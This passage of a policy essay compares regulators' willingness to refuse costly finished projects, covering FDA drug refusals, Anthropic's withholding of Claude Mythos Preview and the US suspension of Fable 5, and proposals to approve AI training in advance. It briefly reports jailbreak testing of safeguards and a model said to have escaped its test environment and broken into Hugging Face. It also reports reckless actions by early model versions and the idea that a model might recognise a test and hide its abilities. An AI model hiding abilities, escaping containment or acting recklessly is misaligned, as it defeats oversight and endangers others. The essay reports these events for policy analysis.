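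The direct cost is the better measure of what one refusal seems to waste, because the larger figures include money spent on other drugs. The median direct cost is less than a twentieth of what Byron had cost by 1984, even before adjusting for inflation. So the FDA may find refusal easier partly because less money has been spent on each drug. But a quarter of the 38 drugs had direct costs above $453 million. Comparing refusal rates for drugs with low and high direct costs would be a good test of this explanation. Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, found only 15 studies of influences other than trial evidence, and none made that comparison.

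### MDMA-assisted therapy, 2024

Lykos Therapeutics wanted to sell MDMA, the illegal drug known as ecstasy, as a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Patients would take it in three supervised sessions combined with psychotherapy. The nonprofit Multidisciplinary Association for Psychedelic Studies (MAPS) had led the research and created the company. Yale Journal on Regulation's *Psychedelics and FDA Approval* recounts that seven years before refusing approval, the FDA had encouraged the project by granting MDMA breakthrough therapy status, which it gives to drugs with promising early results.

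Lykos had two final-stage trials, with about 100 participants each. In the first, 67 percent of the people who received MDMA with therapy no longer met the criteria for PTSD at the end, compared with 32 percent of those who received a placebo with the same therapy. In the second, the figures were 71 and 48 percent. Reason's *Advocates of MDMA-Assisted Psychotherapy Complain That the FDA Moved the Goalposts* (2025), which criticizes the refusal, calls the results impressive on their face.

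Most participants correctly guessed whether they had taken MDMA, according to Scientific American's *FDA’s Rejection of MDMA Psychotherapy for Trauma Draws Criticism from Psychedelic Experts*. Researchers call this problem functional unblinding. People who know they got a drug they believe in may feel better because they expect to, and people who know they got the placebo may be disappointed.

On June 4, 2024, a committee of outside advisers voted nine to two that the data did not show MDMA to be effective, and ten to one that its benefits did not outweigh its risks (FDA, *Final Summary Minutes of the Psychopharmacologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting*, 2024). The two who thought it effective also worried about unblinding but considered the effects too large to dismiss.

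The FDA refused the application on August 8. In its letter, which it published thirteen months later, FDA (2025) gave three grounds:

1. Lykos had trained its staff not to record "positive or favorable effects" such as euphoria as adverse events. The FDA had specifically asked for them, because they help show how likely people are to abuse a drug and how long it impairs them.
2. The trials ended eight weeks after the last dose, although PTSD is a chronic condition. A follow-up study consisted of one visit, anywhere from six months to two years later, and many participants had tried other treatments by then.
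3. About 40 percent of the participants had taken MDMA before. In a national survey, the rate was 16 percent among people with moderate mental illness and 21 percent among those with severe illness. Experienced users are more likely to recognize the drug and to expect it to help.

The FDA recommended another randomized trial, with long follow-up and few or no participants who had used the drug before. It also suggested an independent audit of the trial records, including recordings of the treatment sessions.

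Lykos called the FDA's request for another trial "deeply disappointing" and planned to ask the agency to reconsider, according to Psychiatric Times' *FDA Issues CRL to Lykos for MDMA-Assisted Therapy* (2024). Its chief executive, Amy Emerson, said that the trial would take several years and that existing data could answer many of the FDA's requests, Clinical Trials Arena reported. Rick Doblin, the founder of MAPS, objected in BioSpace's *With Lykos MDMA Rejection Letter Out* that the FDA had never made a lasting effect a condition of approval. He also complained that the agency had not reviewed a late amendment in which the company answered the advisers.

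The FDA's first ground for refusal was solid. Lykos admitted that it had not recorded effects it considered positive, and Psychedelic Alpha's *Unpacking FDA’s MDMA Rejection Letter and the Road Ahead for Lykos* finds it hard to disagree with the agency. Inspectors also found unreported adverse events at two or more trial sites, although people who claimed to know about the events told the publication they were trivial. Doblin has a better case on the second ground, since even a few months of relief from severe PTSD could be worth having. But the treatment stops after three sessions, and Lykos could not say what doctors should do if the symptoms returned.

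A week after the refusal, Lykos said it would lay off about three-quarters of its staff. The company, since renamed Resilient Pharmaceuticals, resubmitted the application in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Q3 2026 Recap* (Derman, 2026). If Emerson's estimate was right, the company probably did not have time to complete the trial the FDA recommended before then.

### Aducanumab and eteplirsen: approval against advice

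In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, on evidence that its advisers had found unconvincing. The drug's maker, Biogen, had stopped both large trials in 2019 because an interim analysis predicted failure. In fuller data, a high dose appeared to slow patients' decline in one trial but not in the other. In November 2020, ten of eleven advisers voted against treating the favorable trial as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug the following June under a faster procedure, because the drug cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain and the agency thought this was reasonably likely to help patients.

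Demand for an Alzheimer's treatment was enormous. Of the 230 compounds with known results that companies tested against the disease between 2002 and 2012, 229 failed, according to *Integration of biological avatars and digital twins for “ex vivo clinical trials”*. Forrest and colleagues report that a congressional inquiry later called the FDA's review of Biogen's drug "atypical" and found that the agency had collaborated inappropriately with the company.

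Few patients took aducanumab after the FDA approved it. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, covered it only for people in clinical trials. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the trial that the FDA had required to confirm its benefit, so the FDA never had to reverse its decision. The company said it was moving resources to other Alzheimer's drugs.

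Biogen's past spending probably mattered less to the FDA than the hope of finally having a treatment, which could raise officials' estimate of B, the benefit, whatever the trials had cost. Money played a clearer role in the 2016 approval of eteplirsen, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Patients' families had campaigned for the drug, and the advisers had voted against it. The director of the FDA's drug center overruled her scientific reviewers after citing a concern that refusal could threaten the manufacturer's financial viability. That concern is not quite the sunk-cost fallacy, because a bankrupt company can't run more trials, but acting on it rewards companies for being short of money.

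### Why the FDA can refuse

Weighing benefit against harm favors refusal more often for drugs than for reactors. A finished reactor will almost certainly produce electricity, so the dispute is mostly about the harm, H. A drug's benefit, B, is also in doubt. If the drug doesn't work, B is zero and even a mild side effect is reason enough to refuse it, however much the company has spent.

Much of a drug company's spending goes into finding out whether the drug works, while most of a utility's spending goes into building the plant. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, a paper on whether drug-style approval would suit AI models, point out that the main cost of such a system is the experiments that precede the decision. So by the time a company has spent the money, the FDA usually knows far more about the drug than it did when it allowed the trials.

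A drug's maker must prove its case, and most of the common reasons for refusal depend on this rule. But the burden of proof can't fully explain why the agency refuses drugs after costly trials, since nuclear applicants carry it too. The board at Byron refused a license for lack of proof, and the owner then paid for more inspections and got the license. A drug company can pay for another trial, but it can't be sure of the result. Aducanumab also shows that officials can require less proof when they want to approve a drug.

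The chance to study a refused drug again probably matters most. Suppose a drug has a 60 percent chance of working. If it works, it is worth 10, and if it doesn't, patients lose 10 through side effects and missing other treatments. Approving it now is worth 2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). Suppose also that another trial would show whether the drug works, at a cost of 1, and that the delay would cut the benefit of a working drug to 8. Refusing and waiting for the trial is then worth 3.8 on average (0.6 × 8 − 1). The chance to study the drug again acts as salvage value, S, and here it is high enough to make refusal the better choice.

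This holds only if someone pays for the trial. If the company collapses and nobody takes over the drug, refusal is worth nothing and approval is worth 2. That is the best argument for the eteplirsen decision. It also explains why the same refusal can be harder to justify for a small company with one drug than for a large company. The FDA still refused Lykos, which was a small company with one drug.

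Investors expect many failures and need the successful drugs to pay for them. Mulcahy and colleagues estimate that allowing for failed drugs raises the median cost from $193 million to $708 million. An investor who holds shares in many companies can absorb a refusal and has chosen the risk, unlike the electricity customers who had to pay for most of Shoreham. This makes refusal fairer and leaves fewer people with a grievance. But spreading investments protects the investors better than the company, as the layoffs at Lykos show.

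The FDA probably faces one less source of pressure, because no town depends on a particular drug for its electricity or taxes. But patients can press for approval at least as hard as a region can. In a 2002 study that Forrest and colleagues summarize, the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter found that the FDA reviewed drugs faster when the disease had wealthy advocacy groups and more media coverage. That study measured speed, as did ten of the fifteen studies in their review, so it doesn't show that pressure turns refusals into approvals.

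Companies that apply repeatedly have reason to accept a refusal quietly. In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) argues that even a profitable drug company depends on a stream of future approvals, because its newest drugs earn the most, and so it tries to behave well in front of the agency. The industry is concentrated enough for this argument to apply, since 20 of the 268 developers that Mulcahy and colleagues studied accounted for about 81 percent of trial activity. But this explains the companies' restraint better than the FDA's willingness to refuse. Lykos had little else in development and complained loudly, which fits the argument, but Commonwealth Edison appealed even though it had other reactors to license.

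### Reputation and earlier promises

In his best-known explanation, set out in the 2010 book *Reputation and Power*, Carpenter argues that the FDA's authority depends on how scientists, doctors, politicians and the public see it. Approving a drug that turns out to be harmful would badly damage its reputation, so the agency is cautious, especially in prominent cases. On this account, refusing a drug can strengthen the FDA by making its approvals more credible.

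The evidence is mixed. One of the studies that Forrest and colleagues review covers 2010 to 2015 and finds that when the FDA went against its advisers' votes, it usually withheld approval from a product they had supported. Another, covering 2010 to 2021, finds that the FDA approved drugs more often than its advisers recommended, particularly after negative votes. The share of newly approved drugs that went before an advisory committee also fell, from 59 percent in 2011 to 6 percent in 2021. The FDA's audience also includes patients and members of Congress, some of whom blame it for delay.

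Concern for reputation doesn't by itself explain why the FDA acts differently from the nuclear regulators, since Justice Douglas expected the same concern to make the AEC approve Fermi 1. The difference probably comes from what each agency's first permission implies. An agency that lets a company build a reactor has suggested that the reactor will be fit to run. The FDA allows a trial because nobody knows whether the drug works, so a bad result doesn't embarrass the agency.

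The FDA loses this advantage when it tells a company in advance what evidence will be enough. According to BioWorld, Atara Biotherapeutics in January 2026 called a second refusal of its cell therapy "a complete reversal of position," because the FDA had earlier confirmed that a single trial without a comparison group could support the application. Senator Humphrey predicted this kind of grievance in 1954, when he said that if the AEC let someone build a plant, pressure to license it would be justified.

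The agency has backed away from some of these refusals. In June 2026, Gardner reported in *Regenxbio to resubmit gene therapy as FDA backtracks on another drug rejection* that the agency was working through a backlog of refusals, issued under former commissioner Marty Makary, that appeared to contradict earlier agreements with companies. Regenxbio planned to resubmit its treatment for Hunter syndrome, a rare inherited disease.

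## Claude Mythos Preview: what is lost when a finished AI model is held back

A drug that the FDA refuses can keep some value, because its maker can run another trial. A finished AI model can keep much more, as the AI company Anthropic showed in 2026 by holding back its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced on April 7 that it had finished the model and would not offer it to the public. No regulator had refused the model, and no US law required Anthropic to ask permission.

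### A company's own decision

Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). This ability could help software makers repair their products or help criminals break into them. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to the model for cybersecurity only. Its safety policy had not required this restriction. The programmer Willison (2026) supported the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

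The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) reports that Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more companies access to the model, and that the White House objected on security grounds. On June 2, Anthropic announced a larger expansion, to about 150 more organizations, after what it described as close collaboration with the government. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

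On June 9, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released a successor in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners, while Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, went on general sale. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger.

Fable 5's main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests for help with hacking, dangerous biology or chemistry, or copying the model's abilities into a competing model. When a classifier detects such a request, an older and weaker model answers instead, which happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Anthropic set the classifiers to catch many harmless requests too, as a margin for error. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful tasks.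 They found none, although a British government institute made progress toward one in a brief test.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out how fast Anthropic moved. In under three months, the company went from considering all existing safeguards insufficient to selling a model of the same class to anyone. As late as June 2, it wrote that it and, to its knowledge, all other developers had "yet to develop" strong enough safeguards. Testing was well under way by then, so Anthropic may have been cautious about announcing a result. But it also said its priority was to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, even if the safeguards were too broad. It had just taken the first formal step toward going public, which gave it another reason to turn its best model into a product.

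Holding Mythos back may have cost Anthropic less than it seems. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials doubted the company had enough computing power to serve more users of the model. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint," according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Yet when it launched Fable 5, it planned to remove that model from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks, until it had enough capacity. A company that can't serve all its potential customers loses less by turning most of them away. So the case is good evidence that a developer can delay a finished model, but weaker evidence that it would give one up.

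### What a frontier model costs

Published figures for the cost of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, range from hundreds of millions to tens of billions of dollars, mostly because they include different expenses. The narrowest figure covers only the final training run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates from the research group Epoch AI and puts the most expensive run as of July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. The estimate includes energy and the share of the chips' working life that the run used up.

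Developers spend much more on working out what to train than on the final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and basic research. The proportions may differ at other companies and in other years.

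Staff cost Anthropic less than computing. Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026) cites another Epoch AI estimate, that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion on computing. That leaves $2.9 billion for salaries and everything else.

| Cost | Estimate | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | About $500 million for OpenAI's released models in 2024 | Sunk, but the company still has the model |
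| Experiments, data and research | About $4.5 billion at OpenAI in 2024 | Sunk, but the findings help with later models |
| Staff and other costs | About $2.9 billion at Anthropic in 2025 | Past salaries are sunk, but staff can work on the next model |
| Chips and data centers | About $50 billion for computing at OpenAI in 2026 | Mostly reusable |

These figures overlap and come from different years, so their sum would not be the cost of one model. The last figure, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, covers serving customers as well as training.

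A refusal would waste much less than the total suggests. Chips that have finished one training run can start another or serve customers with an older model. Their owner can also rent them out. SpaceX, which develops its own AI models, rents part of its data center capacity to Anthropic and Google. Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for one of these sites through May 2029, but either company can end the contract with 90 days' notice, according to Your AI Reference's *Anthropic confidentially files draft S-1 with SEC* (2026). If Anthropic no longer needed the site, it would pay about $3.75 billion for the notice period instead of roughly $45 billion for three years.

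The company also keeps its experimental findings whatever an authority decides about one model. At Byron, by contrast, Commonwealth Edison had put $3.4 billion into a plant that had only one use. A $500 million training run is about a seventh of that, even before adjusting for inflation, so the sunk cost of a single model is still small by nuclear standards.

This could change if training becomes much more expensive. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected training runs to cost billions of dollars soon, and then tens of billions. They had not reached that level by mid-2026, but a run costing tens of billions would cost about as much as the two reactors at Vogtle.

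A government might also refuse a whole class of models rather than one. If officials blocked every model above a certain level of ability, data centers built for those models would lose value, because much of the demand for their chips comes from developers who expect each model to be better than the last. The companies that develop the models would lose value too. OpenAI lost about $21 billion on its operations in 2025, with costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13 billion, according to reported accounts cited by Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. It depends on investors who expect better products. In the spring of 2026, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion (Ruwitch, 2026). The sum at stake in a general refusal would be closer to these valuations than to the cost of a training run.

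### What the owner can still do with the model

Zwentendorf's owners found that converting their reactor to burn gas would cost too much. The owner of a refused model has cheaper options. It can sell the model only to vetted customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, which was priced at more than twice as much as Fable 5. It can add classifiers and sell the model to everyone else. It can also change the model's behavior through post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

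Belfield suggests that regulators could use the same options. If tests did not show that a model was acceptably safe, the regulator could require more tests, more safeguards or more post-training with different data. These conditions resemble the FDA's request for another trial, but they can take weeks instead of years. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the staff working on its cybersecurity safeguards by moving people from other teams.

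The company can also use the model itself. Anthropic's employees began working with an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, six weeks before the public announcement. This use could be very valuable, because a model that is good at programming and research can help its owner build the next one. A utility, by contrast, can't run a refused reactor for its own benefit. If a model's restricted and internal uses were worth as much as it had cost to train, the sunk-cost pressure would disappear.

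However, internal use still carries some of the danger. Anthropic was worried enough about damage to its own systems that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before letting employees use Mythos Preview widely. The model's system card describes reckless actions by early versions. Thieves could also steal a model's file and run it elsewhere. A model that a government bars from sale can still do harm while its owner runs it, unlike a reactor that has never held fuel, which can't have a nuclear accident. To prevent that harm, officials would have to forbid internal use or order the company to delete the model, which would destroy most of its salvage value.

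### Why a few months matter so much

A model loses its commercial lead quickly. On June 2, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. At least one seems to have done so much sooner. Before the end of June, federal officials considered OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a par with Anthropic's restricted models, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026). That was less than twelve weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

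Suppose a new model's earning power falls steadily to zero over the twelve months after it is finished. A three-month review would cost the owner 44 percent of the total earnings (1 − (9/12)²), and a one-month review would cost 16 percent (1 − (11/12)²). The real decline won't be this regular, but a delay takes a disproportionate share of earnings whenever the early months are worth the most. A reactor that opens three months late can still run for decades, so the delay mainly costs its owner interest.

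Developers therefore have strong reasons to press for a quick decision. A slow review can amount to a refusal, as it did at Kalkar. But a model's short life also limits what its owner can lose. Refusing Shoreham deprived Long Island of decades of electricity, whereas refusing a model deprives its owner of perhaps a year of sales. The pressure should also fade sooner than it did at Zwentendorf, which stood ready to run for more than six years. A developer whose model has waited six months probably has a better one that it would rather sell.

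Competition also reduces what a refusal achieves. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that frontier abilities will probably be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. If a similar model comes out elsewhere, people face much the same danger, and the company that obeyed has lost sales for little benefit. The delay can still help if someone uses it well. Project Glasswing was meant to give software makers a head start on attackers. By June, Anthropic said, software makers could find flaws faster than they could check and repair them, so the value of more time depended on how quickly they made repairs.

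A model is also easy to copy. Its owner can run as many copies as it has chips for, whereas a reactor can produce only a limited amount of electricity. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people." The benefit of releasing a model, B, can therefore far exceed its construction cost, C. In June 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year, so a $500 million training run cost about four days' revenue. The comparison is rough, because revenue isn't profit and this revenue came from several models. But it suggests that most of the pressure to approve a finished model comes from its future sales, and that the pressure would be nearly as strong if training had cost nothing.

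Much of that benefit goes to users, including the people who defend computer systems. OpenAI argued in June that keeping advanced models from these defenders leaves critical infrastructure more exposed. This is a reasonable objection to a long refusal, because a model that can help attackers find flaws in software can also help its owners fix them. The objection is weaker against the kind of restriction Anthropic chose, which gave defenders access first.

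### Blocks and deletion orders

Governments have stopped trained systems several times, but most of the early cases were about personal data. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, objecting that the company had no proper legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there, then restored it on April 28 after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data. OpenAI did not have to retrain the model, so meeting the authority's demands cost the company little.

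In January 2025 the same authority acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. The authority could block the service, but the developer had already published the underlying model. Anyone could still download and run it, and the authority couldn't recall the copies that thousands of people had saved.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further and made companies delete models. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete facial recognition models built with customers' photos without proper consent. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete models built with data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance, and required it to delete the images it had collected and the models derived from them.

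Deletion leaves the owner with no salvage value from the model. The FTC demands it on the grounds that a company should not keep what it gained by breaking the law. German courts annulled the permit for Mülheim-Kärlich on a similar principle, without asking what the plant had cost. But the FTC's targets were small systems that were cheap to replace. If it ordered a developer to delete a frontier model, the company would have to repeat a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars, and many more customers would lose a service. The FTC has the legal remedy, but its existing orders don't show that it would use it in such a case.

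### Eighteen days in June

The US government's action against Fable 5 is a much closer test. On June 12, 2026, three days after the launch, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the danger. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* explains that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality.

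The order was an export control, which governments normally use to keep sensitive goods and technology from other countries. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of these controls. Anthropic objected to recalling a model already in wide use, but it supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a clear legal process.

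Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of how the dispute ended. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the tests with other models, many weaker models found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same code. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked more harmless programming requests. On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models.

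The episode resembles Byron, where more evidence from the owner also ended a refusal. If weaker models could do everything described in Amazon's report, the government had little reason to keep the order. Anthropic also says government testers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. But, as at Byron, most of the evidence comes from the company that needed permission.

Officials also had reasons other than safety to end the suspension. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked to "analyze and approve Fable 5" and to strengthen American leadership in AI, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Customers were also losing time. A consultant quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* said the halt would cut short an early period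 of cybersecurity experiments.

When the government lifted the controls, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models, assign staff to help them with testing and provide computing power for their research. Some of this extended earlier cooperation, but the timing fits hold-up, because the company had a finished product it could not sell and the government could set terms. The terms were related to the danger, as at Grayrocks, so this was not necessarily an abuse.

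Before the suspension ended, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners, according to Egypt Independent's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026). This time the request came before a public release. Officials approved access one customer at a time, although an executive order signed earlier that month had only asked developers to submit powerful models voluntarily for a 30-day review. OpenAI complied, but said that this vetting should not become the norm and that it hoped to release the model widely within weeks. OpenAI has since released newer models to the public.

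### The European power to withdraw a model

The European Union has a more formal power. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can examine a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of tasks, and require its provider to reduce a serious risk or, if necessary, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can first hold talks with the provider and accept binding promises instead. It can fine a provider that does not comply up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

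The Commission could begin enforcing these rules on August 2, 2026, and by early December it had apparently not ordered any model off the market. The Act does not make developers wait for the Commission's approval before releasing a model. By the time officials step in, a model may already have millions of users, and withdrawing it would hurt people who depend on it, among others.

No authority is known to have permanently refused a frontier model on safety grounds. China keeps out foreign chatbots such as ChatGPT, but as part of its wider control of information. The lack of refusals is only weak evidence that officials can't refuse, because developers have released most frontier models without needing anyone's permission. The June interruption, the longest the US government has imposed on a leading American model, lasted less than three weeks.

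## The case for and against approving AI training runs in advance

The European Commission can withdraw an AI model after its release, and the US government suspended Fable 5 three days after Anthropic launched it. In both cases, officials act after the developer has paid for training. Some researchers want governments to decide before a large training run starts, much as the combined license moved the main decision on a reactor ahead of construction. Others want governments to decide after training but before release, and some oppose requiring permission at all.

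### Who proposes approval, and when

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made an early proposal in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They thought licenses were justified only for the riskiest AI work, and considered one license for offering a model widely and another for developing it. To get a development license, a company might have to protect its models from theft and assess the risks of each new training run before starting it.

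A fuller scheme, by Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, borrows from the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft:

1. A developer that plans to use more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) in training reports this to the regulator.
2. The developer applies for permission to train. It describes the model, the data, the schedule and its safety measures, and forecasts what the model will be able to do at set points during training.
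3. During training, the developer tests saved versions of the model against the forecasts. Meanwhile, the regulator writes the requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to show that the model meets each one.
4. After training, the developer carries out the experiments and the regulator decides whether to allow release.

Salvador accepts that a government might start with approval before release and later add approval before training, when models become more attractive to thieves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that could enforce such a rule by running a very large training job only with a digital license. The license could expire, so an authority could stop a developer by not renewing it.

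Politicians have mostly discussed approving models before release rather than before training. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced models to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. The White House soon softened that position. In September a coalition that included the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked the Senate for binding government standards and more examination of models before companies use them internally or release them. OpenAI once openly supported licenses for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but policymakers have since moved toward requiring companies to publish safety plans.

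In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro opposes any requirement for permission, arguing that models resemble software or speech more than drugs, that officials would use their power for political ends, and that foreign developers would continue anyway. Castro would rather increase funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests models in cooperation with their developers. An academic article, *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024), argues that licensing is even more rigid than outright prohibition because it makes a service unlawful until its provider proves otherwise.

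The comparison with speech has legal force in the United States. But Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model and not its weights, the numbers that training produces. They expect courts to accept an approval process for training and release if Congress creates it by law and developers get fair procedures.

### The US proposals of 2026

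In early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals on frontier models, and none was law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They differ in where they place the decision:

- Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
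- Under the SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican, government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal use as well as before release. The commerce secretary could block a release.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies on independent verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version, as the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains, let developers publish their risk reports as late as the day of release.

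None of these appears to require permission for an individual training run. The SAFE AI Act comes closest, because CAISI could make a company limit how fast its models' abilities grow or what it puts into developing them, presumably including computing power. Celeste Maloy, a sponsor, described the aim more modestly in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), saying that companies should show they have "done their homework" before a system goes into wide use.

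A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would go further than any permit system by permanently banning artificial superintelligence and creating a federal department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

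### Theft, escape and internal use

Advocates of approval before training make little use of the sunk-cost argument. Salvador's main reason is theft, since anyone who copies a model's file gets the model without paying to train it. Anderljung and colleagues also want regulation to start during development because a model can leak or be stolen before its release.

A researcher at the Centre for Future Generations gives the same reason in *Why we should regulate AI before development* and adds that tests before release can miss dangers, because some abilities appear only when people use a model and an advanced model might recognize a test and hide what it can do. The researcher also expects competition to push companies into releasing models too early. This comes closest to the worry about sunk costs, since it concerns pressure on the decision to release, but the pressure comes from rivals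 and future sales rather than from money already spent. A company would feel it just as much when asking for permission to train.

Events in 2026 made it easier to believe that AI models can be dangerous before release. When the Office of Rep. Lieu announced a bill that would require developers to be able to shut their systems down, it cited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its letter to the Senate, the coalition also complained that companies have not been open about losing control of unreleased models.

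The dangers of theft and internal use are a better reason for an early decision than sunk costs, because refusing to allow a model's release can't prevent them. But addressing them doesn't always require a permit for each training run. Under the SAFE AI Act, models would be tested before internal use. A law could also require strong security at every company that trains large models, without requiring approval for each run. A permit would let regulators check that security before training produces a model that could be stolen.

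### A worked example

How much it would help to require approval before training depends on how often officials under pressure make the wrong decision about releasing a trained model. The numbers in the following example are illustrative, not estimates for any real model. Suppose training a model costs 1 and releasing it brings in 10. One model in five proves dangerous and would cause harm of 100 if released. Officials approve every safe model and refuse a dangerous one with probability q. A refused model is worth nothing.

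| Outcome if officials allow training | Probability | Value before training cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safe model, released | 0.8 | 10 |
| Dangerous model, released | 0.2 × (1 − q) | 10 − 100 = −90 |
| Dangerous model, refused | 0.2 × q | 0 |

On average, allowing training is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 × (1 − q) − 1 = 7 − 18(1 − q)

Forbidding training is worth 0, so it is better than allowing training only if q, the chance that officials would refuse a dangerous model, is below about 0.61 (1 − 7/18). Allowing training is worth 5.2 if officials would refuse nine in ten dangerous models, and −2 if they would refuse only half.

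The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Forbidding training is better if q is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.61 |
| Training costs 3 instead of 1 | 0.72 |
| A model brings 20 instead of 10 | 0.06 |
| One model in ten is dangerous | 0.11 |
| Two models in five are dangerous | 0.86 |
| The harm is 50 | 0.13 |
| The harm is 1,000 | 0.96 |

The cost of training has a small direct effect on the threshold. Tripling the cost raises the threshold by about 0.11, whereas halving the chance of danger lowers it by 0.5. If fewer than 9 percent of models were dangerous, allowing training would be better even if officials never refused approval. People who disagree about approval before training may therefore disagree mostly about how likely a disaster is and how large it would be.

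Sunk costs could still lower q. But a regulator who weighed everything correctly would refuse every dangerous model in this example, because releasing it loses 90 and refusing it loses nothing more, however much the training cost. In the opening example, however, the harm was small enough that a regulator who reasoned correctly would have approved the finished project. When a model could cause a catastrophe, officials would approve it only if they missed the danger, misjudged it or gave in to pressure.

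Nobody knows the real value of q. As of 2013, the NRC had never issued a final refusal for a finished reactor, but its q could still be above zero, because we don't know whether any of those reactors was too dangerous to run. The FDA refuses about a third of new drugs, but we can't work out its q from that without knowing how many harmful drugs it approved.

Theft and internal use change the result more than sunk costs do. If a dangerous model still has a 10 percent chance of causing the full harm after officials refuse it, the threshold for q rises from 0.61 to 0.69. If that chance is above 35 percent, forbidding training is better even if officials refuse every dangerous model.

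### Forecasting what a model will be able to do

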